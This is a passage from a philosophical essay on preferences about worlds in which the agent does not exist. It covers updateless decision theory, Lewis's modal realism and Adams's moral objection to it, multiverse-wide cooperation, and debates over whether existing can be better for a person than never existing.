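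*SUDT*, a LessWrong post, gives a simple formal version. Let P(w) be the probability of a world w before the agent has observed anything. Let o(w, π) be the outcome in w if her policy is π, and let u measure how good an outcome is. The value of the policy is

V(π) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × u(o(w, π)).

The sum runs over every world, including those where the agent does not act or even exist. For each world w, the formula requires only some fact about how things turn out in w given what she would do.

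The post applies the formula to a harsher case. A coin with one chance in a thousand of landing heads has landed heads, and Omega asks you to choose between H, which gives humanity a splendid future, and T, which destroys humanity. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have given humanity the splendid future if it predicted that you would choose T on heads, and destroyed humanity if it predicted H. The policy of choosing T has a 0.999 chance of a good outcome, so under the theory you should choose T, even though you can see that the coin landed heads and that T will destroy everyone.

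One commenter points out that the same formula recommends H if you care how things go in the world you know you occupy but not in the other one. The post's author accepts this because an agent's values are part of the problem's description, and a decision theory doesn't have to dictate them.

But the commenter is indifferent to a world that "the decider" does not occupy, and this description conflates worlds that aren't actual with worlds where the agent doesn't exist. You exist in the tails world of this example, but you never hear from Omega there. A person could be indifferent to such a world because she knows it isn't actual, and still care a great deal about worlds where she never exists.

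### A coin toss that decides whether the agent exists

This case, adapted here from Nesov's, isolates preferences about worlds without the agent. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor creates a woman and asks her to pay 1. If it lands tails, the predictor never creates her, but works out whether she would have paid. It then brings about peace if she would have paid and war if she would not. If the coin lands heads, her answer affects only her own money. She values the heads world at 0 if she keeps the money and at −1 if she pays.

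The table gives the values of both policies for people with different attitudes to the tails worlds.

| | Peace without the agent | War without the agent | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Someone indifferent between the two | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sadsack | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Someone who cares only about the worlds she lives in | no ranking | no ranking | no value | no value |

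For the humanitarian, paying is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. For the indifferent woman, paying is worth 0.5 less than refusing, however highly she values the tails worlds, provided she values them equally. If she valued each of them at 5, for example, paying would be worth 2 and refusing 2.5.

Being indifferent and having no ranking now lead to different results, which never happens in a choice between acts. The woman in the last row gets no advice, because she should pay if we fill her gaps with 10 and 0 but refuse if we fill them with 0 and 10.

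Sadsack's wish never to have existed is irrelevant here, because the coin alone decides whether the predictor creates him. Only his ranking of the two worlds without him matters. In the Prometheus case, by contrast, the policy affects the agent's chance of existing, so she must compare worlds that contain her with worlds that don't. Someone who can't make that comparison could still have a reason, as a chooser of policies, to pay for peace on tails.

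The predictor need not be very reliable. Suppose it is right with probability r. Then the humanitarian's chance of peace on tails is r if she is a payer and 1 − r if she is a refuser. Paying is the better policy when 10 × (2r − 1) is greater than 1, which is when r is above 0.55.

Suppose the coin lands heads, the predictor creates the humanitarian, and she judges by acts. She exists, so she can infer that the coin landed heads. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, paying is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses, as the indifferent woman does. Their different attitudes to the tails worlds again have no effect.

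### Why someone who already exists should pay

Many people who would pay in Nesov's case are thinking of a promise. Anyone who expected to meet Omega tomorrow would want to commit today to paying, since the bet is good before the toss. The woman in the variant can't reason this way, because she comes into existence only after the coin has landed and so could not have committed before the toss.

Schwarz accepts that we can ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, but he does not think the answer settles what the agent should do. An engineer who wanted peace would design the woman to pay. But the engineer exists whichever way the coin lands, so the engineer's preference for peace on tails is an ordinary interested preference, and it gives the woman no reason to pay.

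Schwarz's main objection to functional decision theory also applies here. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never be in such a position again. According to the theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers would probably have left him alone if he were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He thinks it strange that a theory can assess an act by looking only at scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. The woman's payment is an extreme example, since everything in its favour comes from a scenario in which she performs no acts at all.

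*SUDT* defends the policy by treating an agent as a computer program. Even if no conscious version of the agent ever faces Omega's question, the program still exists as a mathematical object, and what it would output affects what happens. A woman who reasons "I exist, so the coin landed heads, so I should refuse" is running a program that gives this answer whenever anyone computes its output. If the coin lands tails, the predictor will compute that same answer and bring about a war.

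All of this is true, but it gives the humanitarian no reason to care now that, by her standards, it would have been better on tails if she had been a payer. She ranks a peaceful world without her above a warring one, which means that if one of the two had to be actual, she would want it to be the peaceful one. She knows that neither is. To pay, she must also give a world she knows is not actual weight in proportion to its earlier probability. She need not think of that world as a real place, unlike someone whose choice is correlated with choices in an isolated universe. An updateless theory requires both the ranking and the weight, but she can consistently have the ranking without giving the tails world that weight.

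One might also describe the weighting as a matter of taste. *SUDT* considers the idea that revising one's credences is really ceasing to care about worlds in which one isn't there to make the decision, by giving them all the same constant value. In the coin-toss case, any constant gives the same result as revising. *SUDT* objects that the two differ when a decision affects whether the agent exists, because the size of the constant then matters and nothing in ordinary learning from evidence corresponds to it. In the Prometheus case, for example, the advice changed when the value of never existing went from 0 to 20.

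Another commenter on the post doubts that updateless theories can accommodate selfish people. If a selfish human is copied, each copy will care more about itself, whereas both copies of an updateless agent will care about the first copy to the same degree. An updateless agent's values are settled before she finds out who she is, so they cannot favour whoever turns out to be "me". The indifferent woman can avoid this difficulty if she is indifferent about worlds that lack one particular woman, whom she could describe from the outside. If she means worlds that lack *me*, it is less clear that she could have had this attitude before there was a "me".

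### Whether the predictor's model is the agent

The predictor may have to model the woman in detail to find out what she would have done. If the model thinks and feels as she would, one could say that she exists on tails while the model is running. The example would then no longer involve a preference about a world without the agent.

The woman would also have an ordinary reason to pay. When she hears the request, she can't tell whether she is the flesh-and-blood woman on heads or the model on tails. If she is the model, her answer causes peace or war. If she is the flesh-and-blood woman, paying costs her 1. If she thinks the two are equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 and refusing is worth 0. These are the same figures as before, but here they come from applying causal decision theory to a single act. With these values, she should pay as long as her credence that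 she is the model is above one in eleven.

One of Schwarz's readers quotes a commenter who makes a similar suggestion about blackmail, that the person facing the blackmailer might be merely a hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real one, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. This is a good answer if the alternative is a possibility that never came about, but a weaker one if the alternative is a conscious model, because a model that was really running could say the same thing with the same confidence.

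The woman's uncertainty is de se. She wonders, "Am I the model?", and she has as much reason to wonder this whether or not the model would count as the same woman. Someone who believes in identity across worlds can say that the model is only a double, so the proposition that the woman exists is false on tails, but this doesn't answer her question.

A better reply is that prediction does not require a conscious model. Prometheus looks at blueprints, and a blueprint of an embryo is not a person. Heighn notes that functional decision theory is concerned with whether two systems compute the same function, and they can do that by different methods, just as two different procedures can sort the same list. A predictor could perhaps prove that the woman would pay without running anything that resembles her thinking.

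The less the predictor's method resembles her, though, the harder it is to say that its result depends on her decision. Heighn holds that a statistical regularity alone creates no such dependence, so a predictor that relied on how similar people behave would give her no reason to pay. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Heighn quotes, doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines two calculators that are alike except that the second shows a minus sign wherever the first leaves it out. They run different algorithms if the second calculator's minus sign has its usual meaning, and the same algorithm if its meaning is reversed. Heighn replies that a calculator's properties can't depend on how people interpret its display, and that the second calculator has to compute the first one's answer anyway. Even if Heighn is right about calculators,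 we would still need an account of which features of a predictor's method make its result depend on a decision that nobody makes if the coin lands tails.

The coin-toss case avoids the problem because its description specifies what happens on tails under each policy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Decisions are not about changing the world* observes that policies are easy to evaluate when a problem comes with a rule linking them to outcomes, but that real situations often lack such a rule. Someone then has to work out what would be true if the agent had a different policy, which the commenter regards as an open problem. Schwarz has a related worry about functional decision theory, which requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from the one it actually has. He suggests supposing instead that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is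 at least possible. That would work for blackmail, but not for the tails world, where there is no "I". There one has to suppose, from the outside, that the woman would have paid if the predictor had created her.

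## Preferences about other worlds if those worlds are real

Someone can prefer one world to another without believing either exists. The humanitarian prefers a peaceful world without her to a warring one, and may think of both as mere descriptions. But David Lewis believed every possible world is as real as ours. If he was right, the war in the second world kills real people, and the humanitarian may wonder whether she should want it to stop. She may also wonder why she should work for peace in her own world, since the same war will happen somewhere whatever she does.

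### Lewis's worlds

According to modal realism, our cosmos is one of a vast number of worlds, and whatever could happen does happen in at least one of them. As Bricker explains in *David Lewis*, the things in other worlds are of the same kind as the things in ours. If there could be talking donkeys, some world contains them, and they are as solid as any donkey here. But nobody can visit them, because nothing in one world causes anything in another.

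Lewis used these worlds to explain what it is for something to be possible. *Possible Worlds I* (2009), a survey of the theory, gives the example of George W. Bush, who could have lost the electoral vote in 2000. For Lewis, this is true because a counterpart of Bush in another world did lose. Lewis also used worlds to explain belief, properties and statements about what would have happened, and he thought the usefulness of the hypothesis was a reason to believe it. He did not think this reason was decisive, and nobody else seems to accept his whole theory.

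On this view, "actual" works like "here". A woman who calls her world actual means only that she is part of it, and people in other worlds are equally right to call theirs actual. Lewis thought a modal realist had to say this. If being actual were a special status, the woman could not know that her world had it, because her counterparts in other worlds have the same evidence and would be wrong to think that theirs did. Bricker also believes that possible worlds are real, but he thinks being actual is a special status. He says he just knows that he is actual, as he knows that he is an individual and not a class.

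### Which world is actual, and what happens in the others

A preference "about other worlds" can be a preference about which world is actual. Let V and L be worlds where the humanitarian never exists, with the Axis winning the war in V and losing it in L. She would rather L were actual than V, and she can have this preference whether or not she thinks V and L are real places. The disinterested preferences that Nolan describes are all preferences about which world is actual.

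The phrase can also mean a preference about what happens in another real world. The humanitarian may feel sorry for the people living under Axis rule in V and want their lives to go better, but those people exist only if V is real and not just a description.

Even if V is real, it is hard to see what it would mean to want it to go better. As Cresswell points out in a footnote, a world is everything that happens in it, so if something different happened, it would be another world. Although the Axis did not have to win the war, it does have to win *in V*, so wanting it to lose there is wanting something impossible, like wanting the number 7 to be even.

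Modal realism also makes it less clear what it means to want L to be actual, since it seems to turn the humanitarian's preference into a wish to live in L, a world without her. Bricker's version of realism avoids this difficulty. He illustrates his view by imagining Leibniz's God surveying the possible worlds before making one actual. The humanitarian can prefer that God choose L even though she is not in it.

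### Adams's argument

Robert Adams raised the moral problem in *Theories of Actuality* (1974), in little more than a paragraph. He asked what is wrong with actualizing evils if they will occur in some other possible world anyway. In his view, our strong disapproval of people who deliberately bring about evils reflects a belief that the actual world is special in itself, not merely special to us. His argument can be set out in steps:

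1. If modal realism is true, every possible good and every possible evil occurs in some world.
2. What occurs in all the worlds taken together does not depend on what anyone does.
3. So whatever a person does, the total of good and evil in all the worlds is the same.
4. A person has a moral reason to prevent an evil only if preventing it improves that total.
5. So if modal realism is true, nobody has a moral reason to prevent any evil.

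Since people do have such reasons, Adams's argument implies that modal realism is false.

A member of an online philosophy forum, discussing sordavie's post *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism* (2004), worried that this argument seemed like wishful thinking, as if we should reject a theory because it would be a pity if morality lost its point. sordavie replied that the argument needs only the claim that we really ought to act in some ways and not in others. Most people are more confident of this claim than of any theory of possibility. According to Bricker, Lewis agreed that if modal realism required a fundamental change in how we see ourselves as moral agents, that would be a strong reason to reject it.

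### Lewis's reply

Lewis accepted that the total is fixed but denied that moral reasons depend on it, so he rejected step 4. He first argued that wanting the whole system of worlds to be different is futile, because it could not have been different. For a modal realist, whatever is possible happens in some world. A system missing any one kind of evil would leave out a possibility, so it would not contain all the worlds.

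The system of worlds could not have been different, so it could not have been better. This is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can affect it. The humanitarian cannot affect the outcome of the Second World War either, but the war could have gone differently, so she can be glad about how it went. A modal realist may still be sad that the system contains so much suffering, but her sadness gives her no reason to prefer one act to another.

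By itself, this point helps Adams as much as Lewis, since it explains why the total never changes. Lewis also needs the second part of his reply, that people's desires are usually not about the total. He began with an argument about prudence. Whether or not a woman survives an illness, many people just like her will survive in other worlds and many will die. But she wants her own survival, not survival somewhere in the system of worlds. Cresswell compares her to someone who knows that somebody else will win the lottery if he doesn't, but wants to win it himself.

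Lewis thought that moral wants are similar. He conceded that modal realism is a problem for a utilitarian who thinks we should maximize happiness for everyone everywhere, including people in other worlds, but he found this kind of utilitarianism implausible anyway. Bricker describes two ways Lewis thought ordinary morality differs from it. First, people care most about those with a special relation to them, such as family and friends, and morality allows them to restrict their concern to people in their own world. Second, even if good and evil count equally everywhere, a person who causes an evil is no less an evildoer because other people cause evils in other worlds.

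Cresswell finds it strange to restrict moral concern to our own world. When people discuss poverty in distant countries, someone often says that we are responsible for our own. This view is common, but it is a substantive moral position that others reject, and a modal realist should not have to accept it because of a theory about possibility.

The point about causes also doesn't satisfactorily explain why someone should save a drowning child. The main reason to save the child is that the child will otherwise die, not that the rescuer will otherwise have done something bad. Lewis could give a better answer by appealing to his view that each person lives in only one world. If a woman wants *this* child to live, a rescue in another world cannot give her what she wants, because the child's counterparts are other children. Her desire is about the child rather than herself, and it doesn't depend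 on the total.

sordavie thinks that Lewis's reply conflicts with his own theory of causation. On that theory, an act causes a harm roughly if the harm would not have happened without the act, and this depends on what happens in the worlds most like ours in which the agent acts differently. A woman who wants not to cause harm therefore seems to be concerned about her counterparts after all. But there is a difference between using a fact and caring about it. A man on a diet has to know where the needle on his bathroom scale points, but what he wants to change is his weight.

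### Two drowning children

Mark Heller defended Adams's argument in *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003). In the first of two cases that Cresswell quotes from him, a child called Righty is drowning. Roz can easily row out and rescue her, nobody else can, and Roz knows all this. Heller says Roz obviously must rescue Righty, and that any metaphysical theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

The other case adds a woman called Lisa and a second drowning child, Lefty, on a distant planet that people from Earth have colonized. Only Lisa can save Lefty. Roz and Lisa are in identical brain states before they decide. The first physical sign of each woman's choice is that an electron in her brain goes into a "spin-up" state if she chooses to rescue the child in front of her, or a "spin-down" state if she chooses not to. By a law of nature, the two electrons always have opposite spins. So if Roz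 saves Righty, Lefty drowns, and if Roz walks on, Lisa saves Lefty. Roz knows that exactly one child will live whatever she does. Heller thinks she may then have no clear obligation to save Righty, and that modal realism puts all of us in the same position.

Heller argues against Lewis's rejection of step 4. Roz has no special relation to Lefty, but Lefty's life still seems to count. If being on a distant planet doesn't make a child's life count for less, it is hard to see why being in another world should.

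But Roz and Lisa may be more closely connected than people in different worlds are, because a law of nature links the electrons, and no such law links Roz to a counterpart in another world. Given that law, it seems reasonable to say Lefty would have lived if Roz had walked on. By Lewis's standards, this may be enough to make Roz's choice a cause of Lefty's death. If it is, her choice is hard for the ordinary reason that someone dies because of it.

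Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that without a causal link between worlds, the modal realist faces a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose Roz considers a counterpart of hers who will do the opposite of whatever she does. The table gives the total number of children who survive in the two worlds.

| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
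| Roz saves Righty | 2 | 1 |
| Roz walks on | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the counterpart does, one more child survives if Roz saves Righty. Suppose Roz cares equally about both children, and let q be her credence that the counterpart saves a child. Causal decision theory holds q fixed, so saving Righty is worth 1 + q, walking on is worth q, and Roz should save Righty. In evidential decision theory, both options are worth exactly 1 because she is certain that exactly one of the two children survives, so the theory permits her to walk on.

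Heller denies that the absence of a causal link matters. If rescuing one child makes it inevitable that another drowns, he doesn't think it matters why. Hill replies that people give much the same argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and that Lewis would take both. Hill is undecided about Newcomb's problem, so he claims only that someone with Lewis's views can give Adams this answer.

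The answer raises a problem for Lewis. Hill rejects step 3 because he thinks Roz's rescue adds a surviving child to the total for all the worlds. But the total could have been different only if the system of worlds could have been different, which Lewis called impossible. So Hill has to ask what would have been true in an impossible situation where Roz acts differently and everyone in the other worlds acts as before. He argues that this situation is less far-fetched than one where her choice somehow controls her counterpart's, because Lewis denied that there are necessary connections between separate things. He may be right, but Lewis's own reply doesn't require comparing impossible situations.

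### What "my counterpart will do it" means

Cresswell thinks the argument gets its force from a misreading. "If I don't save the child, someone else will" can be a good excuse for walking on. Modal realism, however, implies only "If I don't save the child, my counterpart will". To the modal realist, this means that if I don't save the child, I could have done so, which is why I am to blame. If no counterpart of Roz's rescued a child, Roz could not have rescued Righty, and nobody could blame her for failing.

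Cresswell also wants to show that moral obligations don't depend on what possible worlds are. He uses a rule adapted from Fred Feldman:

An agent ought to bring it about that A if and only if, among the worlds open to her, some world where A is true is better than every world where A is false.

In some of the worlds open to Roz, she rows out and Righty lives, and in others she walks on and Righty drowns. If at least one world of the first kind is better than every world of the second kind, she ought to row out. Cresswell holds that this rule is reasonable but does not insist that it is correct. The rule compares worlds with each other without adding up their values, so the comparison is the same whether the worlds are concrete or abstract.

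In effect, Roz needs only a ranking of the worlds that might be actual. Step 4 replaces this ranking with an evaluation of all the worlds together. Cresswell can reject that step without accepting Lewis's claim that morality is mostly about ourselves and our own.

Cresswell also argues that Heller's second case is persuasive because Lisa and Lefty live in a distant part of the actual world. He agrees that our obligations might well be different if someone elsewhere in the actual world always did the good that we failed to do. But this would be a contingent fact about our world, whereas modal realism is not a contingent theory. Cresswell says he agrees with nearly everything in Heller's article except the claim that it is about modal realism.

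A critic may doubt that "my counterpart will do it" means *only* that I might have done it. If Lewis is right, "Righty might have drowned" is true because a child much like her really does drown in another world. That drowning would be real even if we call it a possibility, so someone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs will want a reason to disregard that child.

Cresswell answers with a dilemma. If "it happens in some world" means no more than "it is possible", the critic should be able to restate her complaint in terms of what is possible, and it then loses its force. If it means more, the theory is not an account of possibility, and it fails whether or not the moral objection succeeds. *Possible Worlds I* presents an objection that supports the second alternative. Somebody else's defeat in a separate spacetime seems no more relevant to whether Bush could have lost than an election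 in another country is. If so, Lewis's worlds are just more places with people in them. Adams is then right to ask about those people, but their worlds do not make anything possible here.

According to Cresswell, people who think that other worlds are abstract would face the same problem if Adams's argument were sound. Suppose someone says on a dry day, "If it were raining, Roz ought to lend her neighbour an umbrella." To assess this, we consider a rainy world that is not actual. The worlds where she lends the umbrella and the worlds where she keeps it are equally abstract. If this equality cancelled her obligation, as Adams thinks it does when all worlds are equally concrete, the statement would be false. One could reply that if it were raining, a rainy world would be the concrete one. But "concrete" would then work as "actual" does for Lewis, applying to whichever world one is considering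 from the inside.

### Isolated parts of one actual world

Cresswell's answer does not work for distant places that are actual. In quantum theories on which reality keeps branching, for example, "Someone in another branch will do it" does not mean "I might have done it", because the other branch is also actual. Pruss (2021) argues that these theories undercut half of ethics, just as Lewis's modal realism does. He says that total reality is the same whatever we do, so we never relieve any suffering and only shift which branch we are in. At most, this leaves the part of ethics that concerns the agent's own conduct. A defender of these theories can reply that branches have different weights, and that a person's firm disposition to help gives most of the weight to branches in which she helps. If so, what we are like does affect total reality.

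An island universe, if there is one, is also part of the actual world. Unlike Lewis's worlds, island universes need not together contain everything that could happen. The inhabitants of an island universe may be at war or at peace, and there may be no such universe. A woman who hopes they are at peace therefore hopes for something that could be true or false, so her hope is not futile in Lewis's sense. Lewis, who ruled out island universes, could say the same about a causally isolated part of one big world.

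Bricker doubts that we could ever have good reason to decide whether island universes exist. He mentions that the logical positivists considered the idea meaningless because nobody here could ever check it. If they were right, the woman's hope would not be about anything. Bricker has little sympathy with this view. If we reject it, her hope makes sense, though she will never find out whether it comes true and can do nothing to make it come true.

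Since the island belongs to a world she lives in, the proof about worlds without the agent does not apply to her preference.

### Correlated choices

Caspar Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that preferences about places we cannot influence can give us reasons to act. He thinks physics makes it likely that we live in a very large universe or a multiverse, which would contain other agents who reason about decisions much as we do but with whom we could never exchange signals.

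Oesterheld's argument builds on an idea Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Hofstadter thought that a player should cooperate if she knows the other reasons just as she does, because they will probably make the same choice. Oesterheld applies this to agents who live in different universes and care about what happens in both.

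Suppose the humanitarian wants peace in every universe, and an archivist in another universe wants knowledge to survive in every universe. Each has a fund to spend in her own universe, either on her own cause or on a shared project that serves both. Funding her own cause is worth 4 by her standards and 0 by the other's. Funding the shared project is worth 3 by both their standards. Each therefore ends up with 6 if both choose the shared project, compared with 4 if both choose their own causes.

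The humanitarian is 90 per cent confident that the archivist makes the same choice as she does. In evidential decision theory, the values of her options are

shared project: 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7

own cause: 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.3.

She should therefore choose the shared project, even though it does less for peace in her own universe. With these values, this holds as long as she is more than two-thirds confident of a match.

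This result depends on her preference about the other universe. If she cared only about peace in her own universe, the shared project would be worth 3 and her own cause 4, whatever the archivist did. She also needs some idea of what agents like the archivist want. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about this, and he recommends that all the cooperating agents pursue a single compromise between their values.

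Causal decision theorists deny that the correlation gives the humanitarian any reason to cooperate. Let q be her credence that the archivist chooses the shared project. Her choice cannot change the archivist's, so the shared project is worth 3 + 3q and her own cause is worth 4 + 3q. Her own cause is better by 1 whatever q is.

Evidential theorists can reply that causing something is not the only way to ensure that it happens. Hill quotes an example from John Leslie (1991), who imagines a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe in which his double in the other half does exactly what he does. Leslie thinks that if he wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw a stone at the matching bird on his own side. The example is persuasive partly because the match is perfect. The humanitarian has only a rough similarity to rely on, and she has to guess how closely the archivist's reasoning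 resembles hers.

Accepting Oesterheld's proposal also makes it harder to dismiss Heller's argument. If correlations without causation can give the humanitarian a reason to cooperate with the archivist, they can also give Roz a reason not to save Righty when the rescue is a sure sign that another child drowns. Someone who accepts the proposal can still answer Adams as Cresswell does, by denying that other possible worlds are further parts of actuality. A modal realist cannot use the proposal to try to improve the whole system of worlds, because she is already certain that everything possible happens somewhere, and an act is evidence only about things the agent is uncertain about.

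## Comparing a world with oneself to a world without

Some preferences compare a world that contains the agent with one that doesn't, and these are neither interested nor disinterested. Nolan thinks many people would prefer the Axis to lose the Second World War even if this meant that they never came into existence. Anyone who wishes she had never been born also ranks a world without her above one she lives in. Other people prefer the world that contains them, such as those who are glad the Axis lost mainly because they think they would not have been born if it had won.

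An agent's interested and disinterested preferences do not determine how she compares a world with her in it to a world without her. The three women in the table all prefer peace to war by the same margin, both in worlds with them and in worlds without them.

| | Agent, peace | Agent, war | No agent, peace | No agent, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Someone who wants to exist even in wartime | 10 | 0 | −5 | −15 |
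| Someone who wants never to have existed | 10 | 0 | 25 | 15 |

The humanitarian would give up her existence for peace, because she values peace without her at 10 and war with her at 0. The second woman would not, and the third would rather never have existed even if her absence meant war. Their rows differ from the humanitarian's only by a constant added to the last two columns, −15 for the second woman and 15 for the third. This constant might reflect how good or bad it is for the agent to exist, but many philosophers deny that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing.

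### Preferring a world and being better off in it

Preferring a world does not show that it is better for the person who prefers it. Suppose the humanitarian lives safely and happily through a war fought far from her home. She would still prefer a peaceful world without her, for the sake of the people caught up in the fighting. It would be strange to conclude that never existing would have been better for *her*.

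Rabinowicz once suggested that one world is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, call this unsatisfactory as it stands. Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, objects to such theories because many desires are about other people, while a state of affairs is part of someone's well-being only if it involves her in some clear sense. He accepts that people can prefer not existing to existing, but thinks it would be an equivocation to infer that not existing can benefit them.

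The case is harder when a man wishes he had never been born purely because it would have spared him his suffering. He wants this for his own sake, so he seems to think that never existing would have been better for him.

### Broome's argument

John Broome argued in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999) that it can never be better for a person to live than never to have lived. Applied to Clara, a woman with a happy life, the argument is:

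1. Suppose it is better for Clara to live than never to have lived.
2. Then if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never lived, nothing could have been worse for her, because there would have been no Clara.
4. So it is not better for Clara to live than never to have lived.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that the same reasoning would show that a miserable life cannot be worse for someone than never existing. If the reasoning is sound, the suffering man is wrong to think he would have been better off if he had never existed, however terrible his life is.

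Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, considers the answer that the benefit of continuing to live is the difference between how good your life will be overall if you continue and how good it will be if you die now. This compares a longer life with a shorter one. The same method can't compare existing with never existing, because someone who never exists has no life to compare.

Broome's conclusion is awkward for anyone who thinks that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe two possible futures in which people alive today do equally well. In one, the people who come after us have excellent lives. In the other, the same number of different people have hellish lives. If existing is never better or worse for anyone than not existing, the first future is not better for anyone than the second, and therefore not better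 at all. This is hard to believe, so most philosophers have given up the idea that whatever is better must be better for somebody.

Others reject step 3. Melinda Roberts thinks that a person who never exists has a well-being of zero, which is better than the negative well-being of a miserable life. Ingmar Persson also defends the claim that existing can be better or worse for merely possible people (Bykvist and Campbell 2020, *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*). Bykvist reports Broome's objection that having no well-being is different from having zero well-being. Logic has no temperature, but that doesn't mean its temperature is zero and it is colder than the ocean. Bykvist adds that the main problem is that there is no person for whom anything could have zero value.

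### The guardian angel

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject step 2 instead. They treat "better for" as a relation between two states and a person, which can hold only if all three exist. States are abstract and exist whether or not they obtain, so the state of Clara's never having lived exists even though she did live. Clara is concrete and exists only in worlds where she lives. Since she does live, all three exist, and living can be better for her than never having lived. If it is, then never having lived *is* worse for her, but it does not follow that it *would have been* worse for her if she had never lived, because then she would not have existed.

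A humanitarian can prefer peace to war in worlds without her, although she would have no preferences if one of those worlds were actual. Bykvist accepts this about preferences but denies that the same is true of what is better for someone.

If Clara has no level of well-being in a world without her, we need another account of what makes living better for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a guardian angel who cares only about Clara, and propose that one outcome is better for her than another if and only if the angel would prefer it. When she exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one where her well-being is higher. When she exists in only one, the angel prefers that outcome if her well-being there is positive and the other if it is negative. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also state the idea without the angel, saying that A is better for a person than B if and only if one ought to prefer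 A to B for that person's sake.

The account is circular if preferring something for Clara's sake means caring only about what is better for her. If it means something else, the account may count things as better for her that are not. One might want a friend, for her own sake, to be the sort of person who grieves when others suffer, even though the grief may not be good for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz raise both problems and suggest that a circular account could still be informative about how preferring something for someone's sake is related to its being better for her. Even if it is, it won't persuade someone who doubts that living can be better for Clara than never having lived, because he will have the same doubt about what her angel should prefer.

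### Bykvist's objections

Bykvist accepts that we can benefit or harm people by creating them, in the sense that their lives will be good or bad for them. He denies that creating them can make them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. He argues that a comparative benefit is a gain, so things would have to have been worse for the person without it. This commits him to step 2. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that step 2 seems obvious only because we are used to comparing outcomes in which the person exists.

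Bykvist also argues that their view causes trouble when combined with a common-sense rule about harm. Under this rule, an act is wrong if its outcome is worse for someone and better for no one than the alternative, and not wrong if its outcome is worse for no one. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be miserable, and nobody else would be affected. If they have the child, existing is worse for the child than not existing, so they have acted wrongly. If they don't, there is no child for whom existing is worse, so having one would not have been wrong. They would therefore have to know whether they will have the child before they could work out whether they should.

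The couple could avoid this by asking whether having the child *would* be worse for anyone who would exist if they had it. The answer is yes whether or not they have the child. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use similar wording when they discuss which outcomes are better, because they don't want the answer to depend on which people actually exist. Bykvist grants that a revised rule can solve the problem, but he thinks the revision makes comparisons with non-existence unnecessary, since we could just count the good and bad things in people's lives.

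Bykvist explains the guardian angel's preference differently. The angel wants to prevent bad things from happening to the suffering man, and the only way to prevent all of them may be for him never to be born. Bykvist compares this to a vaccine, which is valuable because it prevents illness. Never existing can be "preventively" good for someone in this sense, though he thinks it is not a benefit, because nobody could enjoy it. The man's wish then makes sense without assuming that he would have been better off.

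In *Being and Well-Being* (2015), Bykvist proposes a better version of Broome's argument. We should ask whether a state could *make things* better for someone, rather than whether it would be better for her if it obtained. Never having lived could not make things better for anyone, since there would be nobody for whom things were better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer a similar objection by saying that all comparisons of incompatible states face the same difficulty. Peace and war cannot both obtain, so when we say that peace is better, we must be comparing the states themselves. But peace passes Bykvist's test, because it could make things better for people who exist to enjoy it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's answer therefore does not seem to remove the difference between peace and never having lived.

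All of them agree that the suffering man can prefer, for his own sake, never to have existed. They disagree about whether his preference matches a fact about what is better for him.

### How a life seems to the person who leads it

Bykvist has also argued that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), he imagines someone who can become either a philosopher in Oxford or a folk fiddler in Sweden, and whose attitudes to the two lives will depend on which she chooses. The table shows her attitudes, with positive numbers for favour, negative numbers for disfavour and 0 for indifference. The figures for the two careers come from one of Bykvist's abstract cases, and the last row and column extend that case to never existing.

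| | Attitude to life in Oxford | Attitude to life in Sweden | Attitude to never existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she lives in Oxford | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| If she lives in Sweden | 8 | 6 | −5 |
| If she never exists | none | none | none |

Bykvist concludes that Sweden is better for her, even though she prefers the Oxford life wherever she lives. She would be indifferent to the Oxford life if she led it, but glad of her life in Sweden. He compares the 0 in the first row with the 6 in the second and ignores what she thinks of a life she isn't leading.

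Bykvist's model assigns no value for her, not even zero, to the world where she never exists, because it covers only worlds in which the person exists and has attitudes. If she lives in Oxford, she would rather never have existed, and if she lives in Sweden, she is glad that she exists. But these are attitudes to a world she isn't in, and on Bykvist's view they are irrelevant to how good that world is for her.

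This supports Broome's conclusion without relying on step 2, but it doesn't show that she is confused about what she wants. If she lives in Oxford, she does prefer never to have existed, and Bykvist's thesis is about her well-being, not her preferences.

### Absent desires

Suppose that well-being consists in satisfying desires, and that a man develops a taste for oysters and gets as many as he wants. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) distinguishes a "proactive" theory, on which the new satisfied desire benefits him, from a "reactive" one, on which only satisfying desires he already has can benefit him.

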